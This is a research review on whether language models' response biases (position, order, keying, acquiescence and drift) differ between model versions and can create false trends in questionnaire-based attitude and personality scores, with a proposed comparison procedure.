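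Classifying free text is also harder when the questionnaire asks for degrees of agreement. Huang's classifiers had to recognise which of two actions a model had chosen. In the debate task that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini had to identify which of five positions an argument it had written expressed, and succeeded only 57% of the time. The failures could have come from the writing or the classification, and either would add error to a score on a five-point scale.

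## Do the biases differ between model versions?

The biases differ between model versions in size and sometimes in direction. Layout usually affects recent large models less than older or smaller ones when the questions have correct answers, but some of the newest models still change a large share of their answers to preference questions when two options are swapped. Few studies test successive versions of a model under the same protocol, so much of the evidence comes from comparing models from the same family that differ in size or training, or models from different companies.

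### The gap between positions on exam questions

Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of successive versions. They moved the correct answers to the MMLU questions through the four positions and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. The gap doesn't show which position the model did best in, though in these tests it was generally the first. Chance alone makes the gap slightly larger than zero, but with about 14,000 English questions this should add less than a percentage point.

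The table gives the gaps in percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, its successor V4, and GPT-5.2, none of them in a separate reasoning mode.

| Prompt | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1.6 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Answer directly, after five solved examples | 10.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Think step by step | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Think step by step, after five worked examples | 1.0 | 1.7 | 8.1 |

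Position bias seems to have grown fivefold from V3.2 to V4 with the direct prompt, but to have more than halved with the step-by-step prompt. The prompt matters as much as the version here. Telling V4 to think step by step reduced its gap by 6.6 points, while the two versions differed by 6.5 points when they answered directly. Questionnaire studies mostly use the direct prompt, with which V4 seems more biased than V3.2.

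Solved examples can also introduce bias. Li and colleagues point out that the correct letters in the examples may be unevenly distributed, so a model could learn to prefer some letters. That may be why V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points.

They also tested five sizes of Qwen3. When the models reasoned step by step, the gap fell steadily with size. When they answered directly with only a letter, it fell to 6.6 points at 8 billion parameters but was back up to 12.1 at 235 billion. Larger models in the same family are therefore not reliably less biased when they answer directly.

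### The same versions in other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test in four more languages, using 1,425 questions in each. With samples this size, a gap of a point or two could be due to chance.

| Language | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 6.7 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Arabic | 9.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Japanese | 12.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
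| Chinese | 7.6 | 2.2 | 20.8 |

V4 had a smaller gap than V3.2 in all five languages, the clearest improvement between successive versions in the study. GPT-5.2's gap was nearly six times as large in Chinese as in English, so a researcher who tested it for position bias only in English would greatly underestimate the bias in a Chinese survey.

The study's most encouraging finding is that models with a full reasoning mode are "nearly immune to position bias". This rests on two models, V3.2 and V4. Reasoning mode reduced V3.2's bias, but V4 already showed little bias when thinking step by step, and it scored lower with reasoning mode on than off. The finding fits GPT-5's results on law school admission questions, which barely changed when the options were reordered. But all of these questions have an answer that the model can work out.

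### When a model knows more

An accuracy gap depends on a model's ability to answer the questions as well as on its position bias. Suppose two versions have the same bias as in the earlier log-odds example (+1 for the first of two options, −1 for the second). Suppose also that, without this bias, the old version would answer a question correctly 73% of the time and the new one 98% of the time.

| | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Gap |
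|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| New version | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The gap shrinks by about 90%, although the preference for the first option hasn't changed. On an attitude question whose content didn't sway either version, each would still choose the first option 73% of the time.

The same problem affects a comparison of how often models choose each letter. In *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 27 models answered 5,320 six-option questions about short videos of people talking. For each model, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the six letters' shares of its answers, which is zero if the model chooses every letter equally often.

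GPT-4o-mini scored 10.2 percentage points and GPT-5.5 scored 0.7. If a model favored one letter and chose the other five equally often, a score of 10.2 would mean it chose the favored letter 39% of the time and each of the others 12% of the time. With a score of 0.7, it would choose the favored letter 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected from an even split.

But GPT-4o-mini answered only 17.5% of the questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing, while GPT-5.5 answered 66.4% correctly. A model that knows the answers chooses the letters they are under, so its choices will be spread fairly evenly if the correct answers are. If GPT-5.5 had known about 60% of the answers and guessed the rest with GPT-4o-mini's preferences, its score would have been about 4, well above its actual 0.7. Knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, although some of GPT-5.5's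 errors may have been reasoned mistakes and not guesses.

The two models compared also differ in several ways. GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model, while GPT-5.5 is newer and larger and can reason. Kang and colleagues give a similar warning about their comparison of models with and without reasoning.

### Preferences among meaningless options

Jeong and colleagues kept the models' knowledge from influencing their answers by using options without meaning. They told each model that it had to choose one of several random strings of letters, repeated this thousands of times, and counted how often it chose each position. Only the layout could then make a model choose one position more often than another.

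GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the end of a five-option list, while the newer GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option. Both favoured the first option when there were four, so testing only four-option questions would have missed this difference. Claude 3 Haiku also favoured late positions among five options, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the middle ones more often.

The study also contains indirect evidence on how uneven these preferences were. The researchers moved correct answers towards each model's unpopular positions and calculated the chance of finding one by position alone. By their formula, this chance is

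n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ),

where n is the number of options and pᵢ is the share of choices that went to position i. With four options, it is 0.25 if the model chooses every position equally often, and it falls as the choices become less even.

The reported value falls from 0.208 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.065 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.034 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.004 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jeong and colleagues consider low values good because they mean that few correct answers come from lucky guesses. But if these values follow the formula, the newer model in each pair also had less even preferences among positions. A value of 0.004 is possible only if the model chose at least one position less than 1% of the time.

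The formula depends heavily on the position chosen least often, so it is a poor guide to how strongly a model prefers the position it chooses most often. Newer models also tend to repeat their choices more consistently, which would make even a slight preference look strong. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differ in size as well as generation. Still, the values are a reason to doubt that better exam scores came with weaker preferences in these models.

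### Choosing between desirable qualities

Current models can differ widely when a question has no correct answer. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. The 32 qualities came from psychological questionnaires about how people see themselves. Each model saw all 496 pairs in both orders under each of eight wordings, with reasoning switched off, and replied with only "A" or "B".

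Yazan reports how often the chosen quality changed when the two options swapped positions (a flip), and a position-bias score. The score is 0 if position makes no difference and 1 if the model always chooses the same position. If the model chooses the same quality in both orders, it chooses each position once, so only flips contribute to the score. The last column shows how many of the flips favoured the same position, calculated from the flip rate and the score.

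| Model | Pairs that flipped | Position-bias score | Flips favouring the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.8% | 0.07 | about 69% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.8% | 0.11 | about 78% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.8% | 0.36 | about 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.2% | 0.45 | about 99% |

Sonnet 5 changed its answer on nearly half the pairs when the options swapped places, and 99% of those changes favored the same place. Many of Terra's changes went in opposite directions, so they look more like indecision. "A" was always on the first line, so Sonnet 5 could have been drawn to either the letter or the position. Yazan asked each version of a pair only once, so some of the changes were also due to chance, but chance would not make Sonnet 5's changes so one-sided.

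Terra's results allow a rough comparison between factual questions and preferences. When Ok and colleagues reordered the options on four-option exam questions, Terra changed 6.7% of its answers, and ordinary variation between runs could explain almost all of those changes. On Yazan's preference pairs, it changed 18.8%, even though two options leave fewer ways to change an answer than four. The prompts and settings differed, so the exact increase means little, but a model can be steady on an exam and much less steady on preferences.

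These four models come from four companies, so the table can't show a trend between versions. Sonnet 5 has a strong position bias in the table, but in Huang's yes/no experiments, the order of the answers had almost no effect on it.

### One model with opposite preferences

GPT-5-mini is a clearer example of a preference that depends on the form of the question. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether eleven models abandon their answers when a user disagrees. The models read 240 short accounts of everyday behaviour and judged whether each action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers then asked for the verdict again, as a free reply ending in it, a yes/no answer, or a choice between two lettered options.

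They also varied the order of the verdicts in these follow-up questions. The order made a detectable difference in 20 of 90 comparisons, most of which involved GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini favoured the verdict listed first by 15.8 percentage points in free replies, but the last answer by 23.3 points in the yes/no form and 12.9 points in the lettered form. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. A researcher who used only one of these forms could conclude that GPT-5-mini has a primacy bias or a recency bias, depending on the form.

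Most of the other models were barely affected by order. When they first read an account, before any disagreement, the models favoured the first verdict by an average of 2.1 points. In 83% of model-account pairs, all 33 answers were the same, even though the order had changed for 12 of them.

This is good evidence that order has little effect on clear moral judgements, but many of the accounts were easy to judge. One describes pouring water on an open wound to clean it, which Sonnet 5 called acceptable in all 21 of its initial answers. The follow-up questions also came after the model had given a verdict, and Huang and Zhang found that giving an answer makes a model more likely to repeat it.

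Harder questions produced larger biases in the same model. In these follow-ups, before any pushback, the tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question was at most 6.6 points for the ten models in the main analysis. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the ten, favoured "no" by about 40 points in Huang's contested dilemmas. A confident objection from the user could also create a new bias, and it moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards "no" by 26.4 points.

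GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the study, showed no order effects in the checks that the researchers ran on it. This could be because it is newer or larger than GPT-5-mini, or because of its reasoning. Nine of the other ten models ran with little or no reasoning, but the researchers couldn't switch off Astra's, so they couldn't compare its results with and without it.

### Changing the training and nothing else

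The cleanest comparisons keep the base model the same and change only the later training. Williams and colleagues made such a comparison in their opinion study, where all the OpinionGPT versions share a base model. They found no systematic difference between these versions and the base model with a persona prompt, so they attribute the order effect to the base model. The shared base model may well explain why all the versions had the same kind of bias, but the bias was more than twice as large in some versions as in others.

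A related effect changed direction between two releases of a Qwen model. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how a model's first yes/no answer influences its next one. For example, a model that has said chess is a sport may become more likely to say chess is physically demanding. Armstrong found a pattern of internal activity that carries this influence, then strengthened the pattern by a fixed amount to see which way the second answer moved.

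In three instruction-tuned models, apparently including Qwen3-4B, strengthening the "yes" pattern pushed the second answer towards "no" on 14% to 49% of questions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B, it did so on 96%. Changing only the opening instructions also reversed how the later model's attention heads used the pattern. Armstrong did not test option order, so this is only indirect evidence about layout, but it shows that training the same base model again can reverse a tendency unrelated to a question's content.

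### Is the problem disappearing?

Most of the comparisons that seem to show progress, or the lack of it, change more than the version.

| Comparison | Questions | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 | Exam questions | Size, which more than doubled |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini | Meaningless options | Training and probably size |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5 | Questions about videos | Size and reasoning |
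| GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | Preferred qualities | Company |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-6 Astra | Moral judgements | Size and reasoning |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Pairs of yes/no questions | Nothing but later training |

Differences in size and reasoning between versions matter little to someone choosing a model, because they are part of the newer product, but they matter a great deal to someone comparing questionnaire scores. If one version answered with reasoning and the next without it, the change in bias may come from the reasoning setting, as it could for V4.

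The claim that layout effects are disappearing is well supported for questions with correct answers, at least in English and when the model can reason before it replies. Training probably helps, because a model that prefers one position scores lower when the correct answer is elsewhere. A position preference doesn't lower accuracy on questions about values, so training for accuracy is less likely to remove it there.

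The evidence on values and preferences mostly doesn't support the claim. Sonnet 5, a recent model, changed its answer on nearly half of Yazan's pairs. In Meyer and colleagues' personality study, response bias fell only slightly with model size. Huang's experiments come closest to testing successive versions on moral questions. The newest Claude Sonnet tested there did not share its predecessors' preference for "no", but it had a new tendency to affirm when the answers were letters.

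## Can changing biases create a trend in attitudes that have not changed?

Two versions of a model can have the same attitude and still get different scores, because a questionnaire score usually includes part of the model's response bias, which can change between versions. The size of the difference depends on the mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements, so a researcher can work out how vulnerable a questionnaire is to this problem before collecting any answers.

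### The trend equation

In the response model that Meyer and colleagues use, a version's score is its trait plus a fraction of its bias. The fraction is the share of forward-keyed items minus the share of reverse-keyed items. Subtracting the old version's score from the new version's gives

observed change = true change + (share of forward items − share of reverse items) × change in bias.

Suppose two versions of a model both have a trait level of 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the old version has a bias of +0.6 and the new one a bias of −0.2. The true change is zero, and the bias changes by −0.8. The table shows the results five questionnaires would give.

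| Forward / reverse items | Fraction of the bias in the score | Old version | New version | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 1 | 3.80 | 3.00 | −0.80 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.4 | 3.44 | 3.12 | −0.32 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| 30% / 70% | −0.4 | 2.96 | 3.28 | +0.32 |
| 0% / 100% | −1 | 2.60 | 3.40 | +0.80 |

If the trait is extraversion, the first questionnaire shows an outgoing model becoming neutral, and the last shows a reserved model becoming outgoing.

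A change in bias can also hide a real change in attitude. If the trait rises from 3.2 to 3.6 while the bias falls from +0.6 to +0.2, an all-forward questionnaire gives 3.8 for both versions. So neither a flat line nor a sloping one is reliable evidence of whether the attitude changed.

On a questionnaire with several traits, one change in bias can look like a coherent change of character. Suppose 80% of the extraversion items are forward-keyed and 80% of the neuroticism items are reverse-keyed. If a model's bias toward agreeing rises by 0.5 and nothing else changes, its extraversion score rises by 0.3 and its neuroticism score falls by 0.3, so the new version seems more sociable and calmer.

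### Trends from a fixed option order

A preference for one end of the list can create a trend in the same way. Suppose again that both versions have a trait of 3.2 and that all the statements are forward-keyed. The old version's answers shift 0.3 points towards whichever option comes first, and the new version's shift 0.2 points towards whichever comes last. The score then falls from 3.5 to 3.0 if every list starts with "strongly agree", but rises from 2.9 to 3.4 if every list starts with "strongly disagree". A researcher who kept to one order, as survey organisations do, would find one of these trends and no sign of the other.

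Averaging the two orders gives 3.2 for both versions, and reverse-keying half the items would also cancel the bias. A fixed option order is therefore most likely to mislead in questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items.

Counterbalancing doesn't remove every false trend, because a strong layout bias moves the averaged score towards neutral. Suppose two versions of a model would each endorse a statement 73.1% of the time without a layout effect. Depending on the layout, the bias shifts the old version's log-odds up or down by 3, but the new version's by only 1. Averaged over both layouts, endorsement rises from about 55% to 69%, although the underlying attitude hasn't changed.

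| Layout | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours endorsing | 98.2% | 88.1% | −10 points |
| Favours rejecting | 11.9% | 50.0% | +38 points |
| Average | 55.1% | 69.0% | +14 points |

The counterbalanced score rises by 14 points, so the new version looks more opinionated even though only its sensitivity to layout has changed. Comparing the layouts separately reveals the problem, because endorsement falls in one and rises in the other.

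### Has ChatGPT moved to the right?

The best-known claim of a political trend is that ChatGPT has shifted to the right. Euronews (2025) reported that Chinese researchers gave several GPT models the Political Compass Test more than 3,000 times each. The models stayed in the libertarian-left part of the compass, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right over time.

The many repetitions make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't reduce bias. On the social axis, 31 of the 43 statements are keyed in one direction and 12 in the other. If the statements had equal weights, (31 − 12) / 43, or 44%, of any change in the tendency to agree would enter the score. Readers need to know how often each version chose each option to tell whether such a change contributed to a trend.

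Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, published those figures for an older comparison. They gave the test 100 times to March 2023 snapshots of the two models. The average economic score was −6.59 for GPT-3.5 and −5.40 for GPT-4, and the average social score was −6.07 for GPT-3.5 and −4.73 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 was closer to the centre on both axes. They describe the options as going from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They also assigned the models political roles, but they did not reverse the order of the options.

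| Model | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 25% | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 35% | 62% | 1% |

The main difference is that GPT-4 gave milder answers. The two outer options together fell from 31% of answers to 3%, which is evidence against a stronger pull towards either end of the list. Both models agreed with 37% of the statements in total, so these figures give no sign that GPT-4 was more or less inclined to agree.

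Milder answers could account for nearly all of the movement. If a strong answer counts twice as much as a mild one, the average answer strength falls 21%, from 1.31 to 1.03. GPT-4's scores were 18% closer to zero on the economic axis and 22% closer on the social axis. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that all statements have equal weights and that the models took the same side on each one. The percentages in the table also combine the models' default answers with those they gave in four assigned political roles.

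GPT-4 may have held more moderate views, avoided strong words, or preferred the middle lines of the list. Neither reversing the list nor applying the trend equation would distinguish between these explanations, because neither detects a preference for the middle of the scale.

Weber and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 50-item personality test. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, openness fell from 84.8% to 75.1%, conscientiousness from 81.2% to 75.0%, and agreeableness from 85.2% to 75.2%. All three of GPT-4's scores were close to 75%. If possible scores run from 0% to 100%, a respondent who chooses plain "agree" for every forward-keyed item and plain "disagree" for every reverse-keyed one scores exactly 75%. GPT-4 almost never chose a strong option on this test, so its three scores were probably as high as they could be with so few strong answers. The drop of about ten points in agreeableness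 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 was less agreeable than GPT-3.5.

Neuroticism is different because it rose from 46.6% to 67.3%, ending further from 50%, whereas milder answers would move a score closer to 50%. The change could be real or could come from another bias, but we can't tell which from the overall answer counts.

A newer study, *Changing Tunes* (2026), asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. It found a small shift to the right, often when a new version came out. The models also hedged more over time. If their answers began slightly left of centre, more hedging would move the average to the right without any model changing sides. Distinguishing hedging from a change of sides would require comparing the direction of each answer with its strength, which the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counts partly allow.

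### Have models become more agreeable?

In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) claim a broader trend in personality. They collected published Big Five scores for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025 and fitted a straight line to the scores for each trait. They hypothesize that models increasingly give socially desirable answers because developers train them on human approval and on text from earlier models.

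They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the fitted values five years after October 2019, when their lines start.

| Trait | Change per year | Fitted value, October 2019 | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.032 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.077 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Extraversion | −0.011 (not significant) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Agreeableness | +0.058 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
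| Neuroticism | −0.055 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

Agreeableness rises by about 0.23 points per year on a five-point scale. Gupta and colleagues found that reversing a printed answer list moved ChatGPT's extraversion score by about half a point. Those scores are weak evidence that layout could produce a difference as large as two years of this trend. The claimed rise in agreeableness over five years is larger, at more than a full point.

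A growing tendency to agree doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. If most of the neuroticism items were forward-keyed, it would have raised neuroticism, but neuroticism fell. Changes in how well models respond to the items' content are a more likely explanation, since all five lines start near 0.5, roughly where a model answering at random would score.

A model with a trait level of 4 on a five-point scale would average 3.5 if it answered half the items based on their content and the rest at random. If the next version answered 90% of the items based on their content, it would average 3.9 with the same trait level. Part of the rise in agreeableness could therefore come from models getting better at answering questionnaires. Social desirability, which Cadei and Internò propose as an explanation, could produce the same pattern even with balanced keying.

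The pooled scores also come from several questionnaires with different numbers of items, and converting them to a common range doesn't adjust for differences in option order or keying. If researchers tended to test newer and older models with different questionnaires, part of the slope could come from that difference.

Comparing scores from snapshots of a single model released on different dates avoids some of these problems. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports Big Five results for three versions of GPT-4o.

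| GPT-4o snapshot | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 3.97 | 3.90 | 3.58 | 3.71 | 3.75 |
| August 2024 | 3.71 | 3.45 | 3.32 | 3.40 | 3.72 |
| November 2024 | 4.07 | 3.99 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 3.78 |

GPT-4o's scores on all five traits fell from May to August and rose again by November, although neuroticism barely changed. A shift towards lower ratings and back could produce this pattern. If GPT-4o had only started to describe itself more flatteringly in November, neuroticism should have fallen while the other traits rose. But training could also have changed several traits at once, so the pattern is a reason to estimate each snapshot's bias, but it doesn't prove that the changes were spurious.

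### What the published trends leave open

Two model versions are too few to establish a trend on any questionnaire. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measures how consistently models treat paired prompts from opposing political sides. Average scores were 40.8% for GPT-4, 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. Consistency would appear to rise rapidly if only GPT-4 and GPT-5 were compared, or fall rapidly if only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were. This test isn't an attitude questionnaire, so option order doesn't explain the changes, but attitude scores could fluctuate in the same way.

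None of the studies examined here separates a published trend across model versions into a change in attitude and a change in bias. Meyer and colleagues provide equations for doing this, but they used them to compare 56 models with one another, not to follow versions over time. The claimed trends may still be real, but they are uncertain without a check for bias.

The check does not always require new data. Anyone who still has the answers to each item can average the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers separately and use the two averages to estimate the trait and bias of each model version. A published total score is not enough. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) studied successive GPT versions and found that their biases persisted and changed across updates. They called for continued monitoring, which will be much more useful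 if researchers keep the individual answers.

Another approach is to use prompts without answer options. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and checks the responses for signs of bias, such as personal opinions and one-sided coverage. Option order cannot affect these responses, but the wording of the prompt still can.

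### Drift under an unchanged model name

People who compare model versions usually assume that each version stays the same, so that last year's scores still describe last year's model. Huang tested this by sending thousands of prompts to three models, then sending the same prompts again days or weeks later. All three ran without reasoning. The table also shows the average change in their answers to the moral dilemmas, on a scale from −1 to +1.

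| Model | Time between collections | Same answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

Luna changed about one answer in seven when asked again, but the changes cancelled out almost exactly. Nearly all its repeats came after about two weeks. The few that came after about three days agreed 82.5% of the time, against 85.7% for the rest. Gradual drift should have produced more agreement over the shorter interval, so the lower figure probably reflects ordinary randomness. Luna's flip rates need to be compared with this baseline rate of change.

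The evidence of drift is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Huang compared its answers to matched prompts sent in June and August 2026 through the same command-line program and under the same model name. With reasoning off, a measure of its order effect shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while a measure of its yes/no bias was −0.273 both times. The order estimate comes from only 11 matched groups of prompts and is imprecise, but the order effect also shrank in two larger comparisons, by 41% and 48%.

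Other behaviour changed in the same period. With reasoning set to low, the model reasoned in 59% of the June trials and in none of the August trials. It also began to refuse to answer two dilemmas it had answered before. Anthropic promises in its documentation that the weights for this model name are fixed, but says that changes to the surrounding software can cause "minor differences". Huang could not identify the cause.

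Because the order effect dropped, a researcher who gave Sonnet 4.6 the same questionnaire in the same layout in June and August could find an apparent change in attitude that came only from the model's weaker preference for one end of the list. The yes/no check would not have revealed this weaker preference, because its result stayed the same.

Consumer chatbots can change even more. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 proposed reforms from 1 to 5. Three changes in the services shifted the answers:

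- Mistral's chatbot switched to a new system on 27 September. The average size of its scores for the presidential actions, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its comments became about three times as long.
- Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different training cutoff on six days. On those days it gave the reforms an average of 3.41, compared with 3.67 on other days.
- Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5. At its highest effort setting, 14.3% of its scores for presidential actions were zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before the release.

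The change was barely visible in Mistral's interface, where the main differences were a renamed privacy mode and the loss of a separate "Think" option. Opus 5 showed no sign of a change, and Anthropic's published instructions for it stayed the same. During the neutral days, Opus 5's scores for all four administrations, Democratic and Republican, moved towards zero. A questionnaire given only in that week would have made the model look more politically moderate than it was a week later.

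Vasilyev also found that scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from two runs on the same day. The items appeared in a new random order each day but in the same order in both of that day's runs, so the new order probably caused most of the extra difference. How far an item moved in the list had little effect. Comparisons between versions should therefore keep the item order the same or put each item in a separate conversation.

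### A procedure for comparing versions

The following procedure would separate most changes in bias from changes in attitude:

1. Give every version the same forms. These should include both directions of the answer list, at least two sets of labels, and a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed statement for every item.
2. Run the old versions again alongside the new one, with the same instructions and with comparable reasoning settings. Mix the versions within each day, and repeat some identical prompts at the start and end to detect drift.
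3. Estimate the trait and the bias separately for each version, and report the score in every layout.
4. Calculate the uncertainty over items, not over individual answers.
5. Accept a trend only if it appears in each layout.

Keeping the forms the same includes keeping the wording the same. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Updating a questionnaire's wording between versions could therefore create a larger change than many of the published trends.

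The cost is moderate. For 50 items, two option orders, two label sets, two keyings, 20 repeats and four versions, the total is

50 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 20 × 4 = 32,000 calls,

or 8,000 for each version.

The 8,000 answers all concern the same 50 items, so they are not independent. To calculate the uncertainty, the researcher first averages the answers to each item within each version, then takes the difference between two versions for each item. A bootstrap repeatedly draws 50 items at random, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. The spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on the choice of items. The forward-keyed and reverse-keyed forms of an item must stay together in each draw.

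If the 50 differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error is 0.8 / √50 = 0.11 and the 95% interval is about ±0.22. If single answers vary by about one point and the researcher instead treats all of them as independent, the interval shrinks to about ±0.03. A difference of 0.1 would then look very well established, even though it could easily come from the choice of items.

Adding items therefore usually helps more than adding repeats. With 200 items and five repeats, the study would still take 32,000 calls, but the interval would narrow to about ±0.11 if the new items varied as much as the old ones. The main obstacle is writing 200 statements that have good opposites.

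The fifth step would reject both kinds of false trend described above. In the example with changing biases, the score falls by 0.8 on the forward-keyed items and rises by 0.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. In the example with a weaker layout pull, endorsement rises in one layout and falls in the other. A reasonable rule is to require a change in the same direction in every layout and an interval for the overall average change that excludes zero. Requiring a statistically significant change in every layout would be too strict, because each layout contains only an eighth of the answers.

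This rule can also reject a real change. If the trait rises by 0.3 while the bias falls by 0.5, the score drops by 0.2 on the forward-keyed items and rises by 0.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait equation gives the correct rise of 0.3 only if the statements are true opposites and the bias affects both kinds of item equally. The researcher should report 0.3 as an estimate that depends on those assumptions, and show the two conflicting results beside it.

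If a version answers at random less often than an earlier one, its scores move away from the midpoint in every layout, so it can pass all five steps without any change in attitude. The researcher should also compare how often each version repeats its answers to identical prompts. If a version shows a stronger attitude but also repeats its answers much more often, it may only have become more consistent. A preference for mild answers can also pass all five steps, so the report should include how often each version chose each option.

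### When an old version has been withdrawn

Developers withdraw old model versions, sometimes within months. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (2023) found that the March 2023 version scored 16.9% left-wing on one political quiz, compared with 75% for the January version in an earlier study. By May, the January version was no longer available, so nobody could repeat the quiz on it. Two research teams had collected the scores separately, so the apparent change includes the effect of any differences between their prompts.

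If the researcher has the withdrawn version's answer to each item, and the questionnaire had enough items keyed in each direction, they can still estimate that version's trait and bias. The new version should then answer the same prompts in the same layout, as well as the balanced forms. The withdrawn version's preference for a position or label will remain unknown, but balanced keying removes most of its effect on the total score.

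If only the old total survives, the researcher can calculate the largest change that bias alone could produce. Suppose the score on a questionnaire with 70% forward-keyed and 30% reverse-keyed items rose by 0.25, and the biases of similar versions range from −0.3 to +0.5. The two versions' biases could then differ by up to 0.8, which would change the score by up to (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.32, so bias could account for the whole rise. If the score had risen by 0.6, at least 0.28 would remain unexplained, unless the withdrawn version's bias lay outside that range.

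Testing an available version is no substitute for testing the old one, because versions differ in their biases. If the old study also left the layout or the keying unclear, the researcher should report the old and new scores separately, without joining them with a trend line.

The problem is easier to prevent than to repair. Whenever a new version of a model appears, researchers can run it and the outgoing version on the same balanced forms while both are available, and store every prompt, answer, date and setting. They can then compare each version directly with the one before it, even after the earlier one is no longer available. For open models, researchers can also keep the weights and the software that runs them, so they can repeat the old test years later.
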